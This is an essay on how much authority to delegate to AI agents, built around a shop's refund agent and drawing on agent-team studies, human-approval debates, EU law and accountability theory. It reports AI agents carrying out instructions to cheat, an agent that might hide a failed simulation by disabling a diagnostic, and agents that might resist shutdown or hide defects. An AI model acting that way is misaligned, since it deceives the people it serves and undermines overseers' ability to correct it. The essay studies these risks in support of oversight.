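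Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards too, but argue that when sites depend heavily on one another, the gains from coordination will still favour the centre. The dispute therefore depends largely on the size of λ, which neither paper estimates. Goldfarb's examples are mainly about people setting up on their own, rather than a shop deciding how to run its agents, but the basic point carries over. If knowledge is easy to transfer, each branch's agent could also have the state of the budget and the week's pattern of returns, so easy transfer doesn't by itself settle where the decision should be made.

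### Fifty copies of one agent

In both papers, the local manager makes her own judgments. Suppose instead that the shop has 50 branches and installs the same agent in each, with the same model and refund policy. Each copy has decision authority over the claims it receives, but only about as much discretion as a Mrs. Fields manager following the instructions on her screen. Head office chose the model and wrote the policy. It can find out roughly how any branch would treat a claim by testing the claim on its own copy, and it can change how all 50 branches decide in the same afternoon by editing one line of the policy.

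In this arrangement, agents use local facts and act locally, but most of the judgement comes from head office. Whether this counts as delegation is partly a matter of definition, but the arrangement has practical consequences. Fifty clerks would apply a policy in 50 slightly different ways, which is unfair to customers with identical claims but also lets a shop discover that one branch's generosity brings people back. Identical agents make both the unfairness and the discovery less likely. Head office could restore some local judgement by letting branches adjust their agent's instructions, or by letting each agent learn from its own past cases, but decisions would then be less consistent.

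Identical agents can also make the same mistake together. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to teams of AI agents answering questions that required facts from several documents. They tested six ways of organising a team and three Qwen models. When a single agent received the false information, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the false information was in the agents' shared material, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Teams using the largest model were the most accurate before the false information was introduced, but their accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

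Part of that gap is to be expected because the shared error reached more agents, but the comparison still shows why adding agents is a poor defence against a mistake at the source. An agent with the right facts may correct another that has the wrong ones, but not if they all have the same wrong facts. If head office types 60 days into the returns policy instead of 30, all 50 branches will pay late claims, and asking one branch's agent to check another's will not help.

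### Software in the centre

The centre can itself be an AI agent, an orchestrator that acts as a headquarters. Researchers can test this arrangement against others far more easily than they can reorganise a company.

The largest such comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), since published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The latest version includes 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising agents and a benchmark. The six benchmarks cover web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The researchers kept the tools and instructions the same and matched the computing budgets. The nine models in the main experiments came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and all date from 2025, so they are several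 generations old.

There were five arrangements. One was a single agent. In the second, agents worked independently and a final step merely joined their answers together. In the third, they debated as peers. The fourth had an orchestrator, and the last combined an orchestrator with some contact between peers. Averaged over the benchmarks, they did as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning steps | Error amplification |
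|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and peers | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

In the full study, the last column, error amplification, measures how much extra computing work comes from failures of coordination between agents, which the researchers estimated from records of each run. The column has drawn attention because it seems to show that independent agents multiply errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator cuts this to 4.4. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google by Kim and Liu (2026), instead describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

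When the study compares failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the 17.2 figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The averages in the table give failure rates of 63.0% for independent agents and 53.4% for a single agent, a ratio of 1.18. For the orchestrated teams, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

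The figure of 17.2 could not be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job split among n agents, each of which makes a mistake with probability p, where a single surviving mistake ruins the whole job. The job then fails with a probability of at most n × p, so a team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The independent teams had three agents, so they could fail at most three times as often.

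By the same arithmetic, an orchestrator that checks the agents' work could prevent most failures. If each of three agents errs 5% of the time, the job fails 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the time. If the orchestrator catches four errors in five, each part goes wrong 1% of the time and the job fails about 3% of the time. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are unrelated and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch each one. Neither assumption holds for a shared error like the mistyped returns policy, and an orchestrator working from the same policy might catch nothing.

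### When an orchestrator helps

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrated team completed 63.1% of tasks against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The relative loss was largest for independent agents, at 70.0%, and was 50.3% for orchestrated teams. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

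Teams also sometimes did better without a centre. In web browsing, teams of peers did best, gaining 9.2% over a single agent, while the orchestrated team gained 0.2%. Even in financial analysis, peers gained 74.5%, nearly as much as the orchestrated team.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict performance from features of the model, the task and the team. In configurations held back from the fitting, it explains about 37% of the variation (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. In an earlier version, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, the R² was 0.513, so the fit loosened as the range of tasks grew. The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores, and it identified the best one for 87% of held-back configurations. But for three newer models tested on web browsing, it always predicted that the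 orchestrator with peers would do best, and that arrangement never did.

Their most robust finding is that teams of agents stop improving results once a single agent succeeds roughly 45% of the time. If that held for refunds, a refund agent above that rate would gain nothing from an orchestrator.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this on customer service, which is much closer to the refund desk. AI agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer under a written policy. They compared a single agent with a team built from the same model, in which an orchestrator spoke to the customer, another agent used the database and a third advised on policy. Of the 13 combinations of model and type of business that passed the basic checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in the other. Across the 12 in the main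 analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In retail, OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model succeeded in 76% of conversations alone and 48% as a team.

The 45% rule was wrong in the two combinations where a single agent was clearly below that level. It predicted that a team would help, but the team did worse than the single agent by 13 and 22 points. The team often used up its computing allowance before finishing, although the allowance was about four times what a single agent typically needed. Removing the limit in three of the weakest cases at best brought the team level with the single agent.

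The result on wrongful database changes may matter more to a shop, since these include refunds that should not have gone out. Preventing such changes is the main reason to put a checker in the middle. Single agents made them in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are limited as evidence about orchestrators in general because this one could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix that improved this in a small trial, but did not repeat the full experiment. The missing descriptions also created a small case of Hayek's problem, because the agent giving the orders didn't know what the agent carrying them out could do.

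Other work from 2026 also finds weakness in the orchestrator. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of agent system and attributed only 32.4% of them to the agents carrying out the work, and most of the rest to the orchestrator. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system with no orchestrator to assign tasks. Its agents post what they find in a shared store and build on one another's messages. Results kept improving up to 128 agents. When the researchers gave seven working agents an eighth that failed at every step, the group scored as well as before, because no other agent was waiting for it.

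The shop could use this idea. Noticing 20 pairs of split boots requires seeing all the claims, but it doesn't require an agent that gives orders. A program that counts returns by product would find the bad batch, and each refund agent could keep deciding its own claims.

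## The case for a human decision at consequential steps

Some people think a person should make certain decisions, however much the software knows. They would let an AI agent do routine work but have it wait for a person to decide before any step that matters. Having a refund agent refer the decision to head office wouldn't necessarily satisfy them, because head office may also be software.

*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission online forum, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle their inbox for a week. Most of the work is harmless sorting and drafting, but then the agent judges one message urgent and sends a reply that commits the user to a financial arrangement. The user authorised the agent, but in Valente's view the agent made that decision.

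Many experts support some version of this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, list human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent among ten principles for managing agents. Requiring a human decision before the agent acts is a stronger demand, because a person can oversee an agent, and even switch it off, without approving its actions in advance.

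### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls:

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
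| Router | Chooses which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to put into it | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each next step and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The refund agent is a multi-step agent.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news coverage, and identified 14 values at stake in the use of agents, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that more autonomy increases the risks for nine of these values and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, including efficiency and equity. The risk to accuracy can grow with the number of steps. A router that makes a mistake takes one wrong path, but a multi-step agent may build its later steps on the error. An agent that gets each step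 right 99% of the time gets ten steps in a row right only about 90% of the time.

The researchers based this classification on reasoning and did not measure how much harm systems cause at each level. Their argument is most convincing at the top of the scale. Developers of less autonomous systems control what code the system can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that no developer foresaw. This suggests that risk jumps at the last level more than it rises steadily.

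The scope of their proposed ban is also unclear. On their scale, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, and coding agents now do this routinely. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt a confined coding agent. The scale also doesn't reflect how much harm an agent could do. A coding agent sealed off from the internet may rank at the top and do no harm, while a lower-ranked multi-step agent with access to the shop's bank account could empty the account.

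Mitchell and colleagues favor semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can refuse what the system is about to do, over a ban on all agents. As a warning, they describe a nuclear false alarm in which computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. (The paper dates this to 1980, but its footnote cites an article about a 1979 alarm.) The episode is a good argument for a human decision before a missile launch, but most decisions that companies delegate are nothing like launching a missile.

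### Three reasons to wait

A shop and an army might want a person to decide for different reasons. An autonomous weapon is a useful comparison with the refund agent because much more is at stake. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

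One reason to have a person approve an action is that nobody can undo it. This applies fully to killing someone and only weakly to a refund, since the shop can ask for its money back, or pay later if it wrongly refused. Many irreversible actions are trivial, though. An agent can't unsend an email thanking a customer for an order, but few people would want to approve each one.

A mistake does more harm when it cannot be undone. Under the break-even rule for refunds, that can make human review worthwhile even if it seldom catches an error, as before a missile strike. But review is still pointless if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the software, so the argument from irreversibility depends on how good the software is. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as it did to the French soldiers near Bihac.

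Another reason is that deciding to attack takes moral judgement. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports a point from the International Committee of the Red Cross that a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, and that recognising the surrender may depend on understanding a gesture in context.

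Most refunds need no such judgement, because the sole is either split or intact. A few do, as when a claim arrives three days late because the customer was in hospital. A kind clerk would probably pay, and an agent could do the same if its instructions allowed it. So this reason also depends on how good the software is, and it would be weaker if a machine could recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier.

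The third reason is that the person affected is owed a human decision, however capable the software is. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies "a moral red line that we cannot cross", and says that better technology cannot fix the problem. On this view, even a weapon that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed. A sceptic could reply that a soldier who shells a map reference hasn't considered each victim either, and that a civilian would rather survive a machine's decision than die from a human one. But if software came to make better decisions than people, only this reason would still favour waiting for a human decision.

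It is hard to see why a customer should be entitled to a human decision on an ordinary refund. She is owed her $60 and probably doesn't mind who or what sends it. Her claim to a human decision is much stronger if the agent accuses her of fraud and closes her account.

### Someone who might refuse

A person in the chain can also refuse to do something dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people delegate a task in which cheating pays. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each dot they reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two gained them four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways:

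| Who reported, and how | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The example data showed honest reports, occasional cheating or nothing but sixes. This experiment had 597 participants. In another version, 801 other participants could choose whether to delegate, and the honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same.

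Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. But nobody used the dial to instruct a human, so the vagueness of the instruction may explain the cheating better than the use of AI does. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, the researchers found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked people to.

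The larger difference was that AI agents obeyed instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out an average of about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The researchers tried six warnings, and the most effective was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions.

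The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The stakes were also tiny. Still, telling an agent at the refund desk to keep refund costs down is clearly similar to setting the dial. The agent might then reject valid claims without being told to. A clerk who had to sign each refusal might object, but the manager who gave the instruction probably wouldn't. If human approval is meant to catch dishonesty, the approver should be someone other than the person who set the goal.

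### What the law requires

EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems but seldom makes them wait for a person's approval. The oversight duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

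A stop button lets someone halt an agent that is already paying refunds, but it doesn't require the agent to get approval first. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only when a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera. At least two competent people must then confirm the match separately. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match could do some of its worst harm in those areas. Article 26 partly makes up for the exception by barring police from taking legal decisions against someone based solely on a system that identifies people after the event.

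None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and migration among the areas, and medical devices and lifts among the products. It adds that systems already in use by those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

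The areas Legal 500 names do not include customer refunds. The shop already has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but it could probably let the agent pay every claim without breaching the oversight rules. Separate liability law governs who pays for harm. Valente considers Article 14 inadequate for agents because its drafters had in mind systems that make recommendations for a person to review. Valente wants the law to list actions that no agent may take alone, even with the user's consent, including signing contracts and making irreversible medical decisions.

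For weapons, the equivalent demand is "meaningful human control", which UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes as a priority for many states. According to Al Bayan, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit what they may attack, where and for how long, and require a way to deactivate them. People would then exercise control mainly by setting limits in advance, as the shop does with its $100 limit, and would not need to approve every strike.

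Governments have not yet agreed to any such rules. At a week of talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

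Supporters of binding rules had wanted much more. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. In Geneva, according to Al Bayan, about 100 states supported negotiating binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel said existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Existing law covers autonomous weapons, but states have not yet agreed on specific rules about human control.

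### Only the steps that matter

The main objection to requiring human approval is that waiting for it removes most of the benefit of using an agent. If every refund needs a clerk's approval, the customer waits almost as long as before and the shop still pays the clerk.

People who favour human decisions reply that only consequential steps need to wait. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims a month and a review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours of clerks' time. If only the 4% of claims above $100 need approval, reviews would take about 33 hours, and the other 96% would get an answer at once. Valente adds that people who are asked for approval too often start to approve everything without looking. Fewer requests should therefore lead to better checks, provided people can check an agent's work at all.

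This works well for refunds, where large claims are rarely urgent. It works less well when the most important step can't wait, as with an incoming missile. Valente lists four properties that determine whether an agent may act alone: how much time there is for review, whether the action can be undone, how much is at stake, and how far the action expresses who the user is. When there is no time, people can't usefully review the action, but they can set limits beforehand or give it up.

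### When small actions add up

The reply also depends on someone being able to tell in advance which steps are consequential. The easiest test to program is the amount of money involved, but it misses actions that matter only in combination. Suppose the agent pays 400 refunds of $50 in a month. Each is below the $100 limit, so no person sees any of them. Together they cost $20,000, which is the shop's monthly limit in the earlier example.

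The obvious remedy, a limit on the running total, does not by itself get the earlier refunds reviewed. If the agent has to stop at $15,000, it reaches that point after 300 refunds of $50, and the next customer has to wait for a clerk. The clerk who opens her claim finds an ordinary $50 refund and correctly approves it, without learning anything about the previous 300.

The total doesn't show what the refunds have in common either. They may just reflect a busy month, but they could also come from a bad batch of boots, a fraudster using one address or a run of late claims. Software can count the refunds in any of these categories, but someone has to think of the category first.

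Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. As a remedy, Valente proposes that companies report an index of how far decisions have shifted from users to agents over time. The index could show that the agent was making far more decisions than before, but not whether those decisions were bad for the shop.

The consequential step may also come earlier than it seems. If the agent emails a customer to promise a refund and then asks a clerk to approve the payment, the request comes too late, because the clerk can refuse only by breaking the shop's promise.

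With the 400 refunds, a person needs to decide whether to keep paying late claims or stop selling the boots. They can't settle that by approving or refusing a single $50 payment.

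## The case for delegating the action but keeping a human owner

Each of the shop's 400 refund claims needs an answer within minutes. Over the following weeks, someone also has to notice if the boots are faulty or the returns policy is being applied less strictly, and act on it. People who favour a human owner would leave the claims to the agent and give the slower decisions to a named person, who stays accountable for the results, as a commander does under mission command.

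The owner may never see an individual claim. She does most of her work before the agent starts, by deciding what it may do, and afterwards, by reviewing the combined results of its decisions.

### How an accountability gap opens

Suppose the shop installs its refund agent without naming an owner. An engineer connects it to the payment system in March, then moves to another project. Customer service writes its instructions, and an outside company supplies the model. In December, finance finds that refunds are $100,000 over budget. Customer service says it never approved those payments. The engineer says the agent worked as designed, and the supplier says the shop wrote the instructions.

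All of them may be right. The engineer could have changed the agent at any time but wasn't responsible for watching the refund budget. The head of customer service has to explain the overspending but never had access to the agent's settings. An accountability gap opens when one person has the power to change an agent and another has the duty to answer for it. Naming an owner gives both to the same person.

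Many firms seem not to have done this. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK. A third did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. The article also cites a report from the Wharton business school in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Neither figure measures who owns particular agents. A firm may have a chief AI officer but no owner for its refund agent, or the reverse.

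### Consequences that fall on someone else

A clerk knows she could lose a promotion or her job if she overpays customers, and this can influence her before she pays. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that nothing comparable influences an AI agent. People can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but the consequences of its decision fall on them and their organisation after the act. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

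The paper's main example is an agent that has to recover a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It can read the error logs, change the settings and rerun the job. Suppose the run failed because the simulated system became unstable, or because a diagnostic showed that a quantity that should stay constant was drifting. The agent could add artificial damping, accept less exact solutions or drop the diagnostic. Any of these changes might make the job finish but would hide evidence that the simulation was wrong.

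A human scientist could take the same shortcut, but would know that colleagues might find out. The agent might also foresee the harm, but DeBardeleben argues that foreseeing a consequence is different from bearing it, so an agent that developers reward for finishing jobs may go ahead anyway.

Four ideas that people often treat as interchangeable do different work here. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.)

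| Mechanism | What it acts on | What it contributes | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Makes good conduct more likely | Give the agent a stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | A human decision-maker | Makes that person's future depend on the decision | Carry over to software that has nothing to lose |
| Liability | The company that uses or sells the agent | Gives the company a reason to prevent and repair harm | Reach the agent except through the company's choices |
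| Structural trust | The agent's surroundings | Limits its authority and makes important actions reviewable and reversible | Turn the agent into a responsible party |

In the simulation example, liability might make the laboratory pay for a false result, but someone has to lock the diagnostic beforehand to keep the agent from switching it off. DeBardeleben therefore wants the system around the agent to provide the discipline that a person would feel. One process would propose a change, and another, with different information, would review it. Sensitive changes would wait for approval, and an auditor would later look for patterns across many decisions.

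This argument is based on how institutions work. DeBardeleben does not measure how much the fear of consequences improves people's conduct, and accepts that the pressure on them is often weak and unfair. The cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues also suggest that fear is not all that restrains people, because human agents refused most instructions to cheat fully even though refusing cost them money. If much of that restraint comes from conscience or habit, training might produce something similar in software. But even a very well-behaved agent would need someone else to explain and correct its mistakes, which is enough to justify an owner.

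### Giving an agent something to lose

Developers could try to remove the asymmetry by giving agents a stake. Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to do this in a future market where agents hire one another. An agent would put down a deposit before starting a task and could lose it if a panel ruled that the work was bad. Agents would also build reputations, and a poor record would reduce their future earnings.

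DeBardeleben doubts that penalties would deter today's agents, because most have no lasting preferences about their own future. An agent that wanted to keep operating might be worse, because it might resist being shut down or hide its defects to protect its authority. Penalties would help only if people could impose them reliably without giving the agent new reasons to evade control.

The deposit is also the shop's money, so if its refund agent forfeits $500, the shop loses $500. That may well make the shop more careful, but only by penalising the owner's organisation, as liability does. Reputation can be useful even if agents don't care about it, since buyers can avoid agents with bad records. However, Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

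### Jobs that last longer than a task

The idea that someone above the agent should hold the longer commitments has a precedent in the work of Elliott Jaques, a Canadian-born psychoanalyst and management theorist. *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, an article in strategy+business, traces his idea to a dispute over fair pay around 1950 at Glacier, a British metalworking firm. Shop stewards pointed out to Jaques that the firm calculated pay over longer periods for more senior staff, from hourly rates on the factory floor to annual salaries for executives.

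Jaques developed this into the time-span of discretion, which ranks a job by its longest task. A maintenance worker might finish everything within a day, whereas a marketing executive might take two years to launch a new soap. The lower levels of the ranking, with the pay that Jaques believed people felt to be fair, are:

| Level | Longest task | Typical job | Fair pay relative to level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
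| 1 | 1 day to 3 months | Sales clerk, machine operator | 1 |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Department head | 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | Plant manager | 6 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Head of a large division | 12 |

Three more levels lead up to the heads of the largest corporations, who work to horizons of 50 to 100 years. In Jaques's scheme, managers also answer for what their subordinates produce and cannot blame them for failures. They therefore need enough authority to influence the results, such as a veto over who joins their team.

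Jaques ranked jobs by how long their tasks take. Paying for a pair of boots takes seconds, while keeping to an annual refund budget takes a year and a contract with a courier might last two. By this measure these are different jobs, and a shop that fills only the lower one has nobody looking after the budget. The case for giving the higher job to a human rests more on accountability, the other half of Jaques's scheme, because whoever holds that job has to answer for the results. The ranking alone doesn't show that the job needs a human. Jaques matched people to levels by their ability to handle complexity, so an agent that could carry out a two-year plan would seem to qualify for it.

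For jobs made up of one short task after another, Jaques instead measured how long slightly poor work could continue before the manager noticed. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, give the example of a clerk who should check at least 30 invoices a day. If she slips to 28 or 29, she is about 15 behind after two working weeks. Her manager may need another week or two to be sure something is wrong, so her time-span is about four weeks.

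This measure fits the refund agent well. In the earlier example, the agent pays $12,000 a month in late claims. If the owner checks the reasons for refunds every day, she can stop the payments after about $400. If she checks once a month, the mistake costs $12,000, and if nobody checks until the annual accounts, it costs $144,000. In the last case, the shop has given the agent a year's discretion, though it thought it was delegating a task that takes seconds.

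### How well the theory holds up

Laner and colleagues spent 18 months testing the time-span technique, partly in factories around San Francisco Bay. They found that it depends too much on a single extreme value, so an interviewer who misses one rare but long task will rank the job wrongly. Trained analysts also disagreed about low-level jobs, and the separate methods for different kinds of work may not form one continuous scale. Workers at Glacier itself refused to have their pay set using the technique, even as a trial, probably because they thought skill and effort should count too. Laner and colleagues still considered it valuable for managerial jobs, where the measurements agreed better and no rival method existed.

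*Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) gives partial support for Jaques's ideas. Among 152 public employees, his measure of work predicted actual pay, and the employees' views of what would be fair stayed stable over three months. Neither result shows whether a firm does better when its managers answer for their subordinates' results.

The theory's most controversial claim is that people are born with a certain capacity for complex work. In *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, a sympathetic account, Ivanov says this capacity matures along a predictable path, regardless of education or social status. Someone near the top of level 2 at age 20 should reach the top of level 5 by 70. Ivanov also cites research in which the more capable candidate won every US presidential election, a perfect fit that raises suspicion about how the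 researcher scored the candidates. According to strategy+business, critics have attacked Jaques's system as rigid and mechanistic, and the management writer Gareth Morgan dismissed it as "old-economy stuff".

Some commitments outlast the tasks that affect them, so someone's job has to last as long as the commitment. That is enough to justify having an owner, without the much stronger claims about inborn ability or fair pay.

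### What an owner must be able to do

An owner with a title and no access to the agent cannot do the job. At the refund desk, she needs to be able to:

- Set limits. She decides which claims the agent may pay, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. DeBardeleben recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and having it refuse to act when its authorisation is unclear.
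- See results in total. She needs refunds by product, reason, address and week. She also needs a history of the agent's permissions, because its authority can grow through a series of small changes that each look reasonable.
- Change or stop the agent. The stop control has to work from outside the agent. If the agent has passed permissions to others, Tomašev and colleagues would have the system cancel those as well.
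- Repair harm. She needs the money and the authority to pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, reopen an account or correct a record.
- Hand over the role when she leaves. Her successor needs to know the limits, the reasons for them and any problems still open. Otherwise the shop is back to the engineer who moved on after March.

Reversibility affects how much of this can be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the system can give a task to another agent after a reversible failure, but that an irreversible failure in a critical task should stop the work at once or go to a person. For instance, if the refund agent can't find an order, another agent can search again. But if it's unclear whether a large payment went through, trying again could pay the customer twice.

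### One owner, many agents

An owner with all these powers may still be unable to use them because they oversee too many agents. Span of control is the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents but give no standard number, since it depends on how complex the work is and how serious a mistake would be. A manager who spent a whole 40-hour week watching 200 agents alone would have 12 minutes for each. That might be plenty for agents that track parcels but far too little for agents that negotiate contracts.

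The owner's intent can also get lost when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the owner tells an orchestrator to put things right for customers who received faulty goods. The orchestrator tells another agent to resolve complaints quickly, and that agent tells the refund agent to close every case within two minutes. The refund agent finds that the fastest way to do this is to pay everyone. No instruction was outrageous, but the last one has little to do with what the owner wanted.

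Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule. They want agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous.

They also propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in a chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Accepting liability is harder than stopping because an agent has no money or legal standing of its own. A company would have to agree in advance to cover any liability the agent accepts.

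### Owners in regulation

Regulators have already tried versions of human ownership. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it restrict what an agent can access, divide responsibility for the agent among identified people and decide which actions need human approval.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is much stricter. Regulators must approve people for the most senior roles, and a written statement sets out what each person is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The rules also cover handovers, so that a new senior manager gets the information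 the job requires.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence if the car drives badly while driving itself. That person becomes responsible again if the car signals for a human to take over and allows enough time to do so.

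| Arrangement | Who answers | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | People whom each organisation chooses | The framework has no penalties of its own |
| Senior Managers Regime | A named individual for each area of the firm | A personal fine or a ban |
| Automated Vehicles Act | A company for each authorised vehicle | A fine or loss of authorisation |

The financial regime is the closest to what supporters of a human owner want for AI agents, because a manager can feel personally at risk in a way a company can't. The vehicle law has the advantage of placing responsibility on the party that can change the software, which a shop manager may not be able to do.

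A case from banking suggests how personal responsibility might work when someone else's technology fails. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier that carried out the move.

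The evidence that naming an owner changes conduct is weak. Most firms surveyed for the regulator's 2020 review of the Senior Managers Regime believed that behaviour had improved. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator so, and the review did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

Police in Oakland, California, tried something similar under the influence of Jaques's ideas. Each lieutenant had been in charge for an eight-hour shift, but the department made each one accountable for one neighbourhood around the clock. Recorded crime in the area rapidly fell by 25%, according to strategy+business, and a captain there credited the lieutenants' better knowledge of residents and their problems. This fits the argument well, because when everyone is responsible only for a shift, nobody is responsible for a drug market that operates all week. However, the department also made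 the districts smaller, crime may have been falling anyway, and a consultant who worked with Jaques had designed the change.

### An owner who could not read the code

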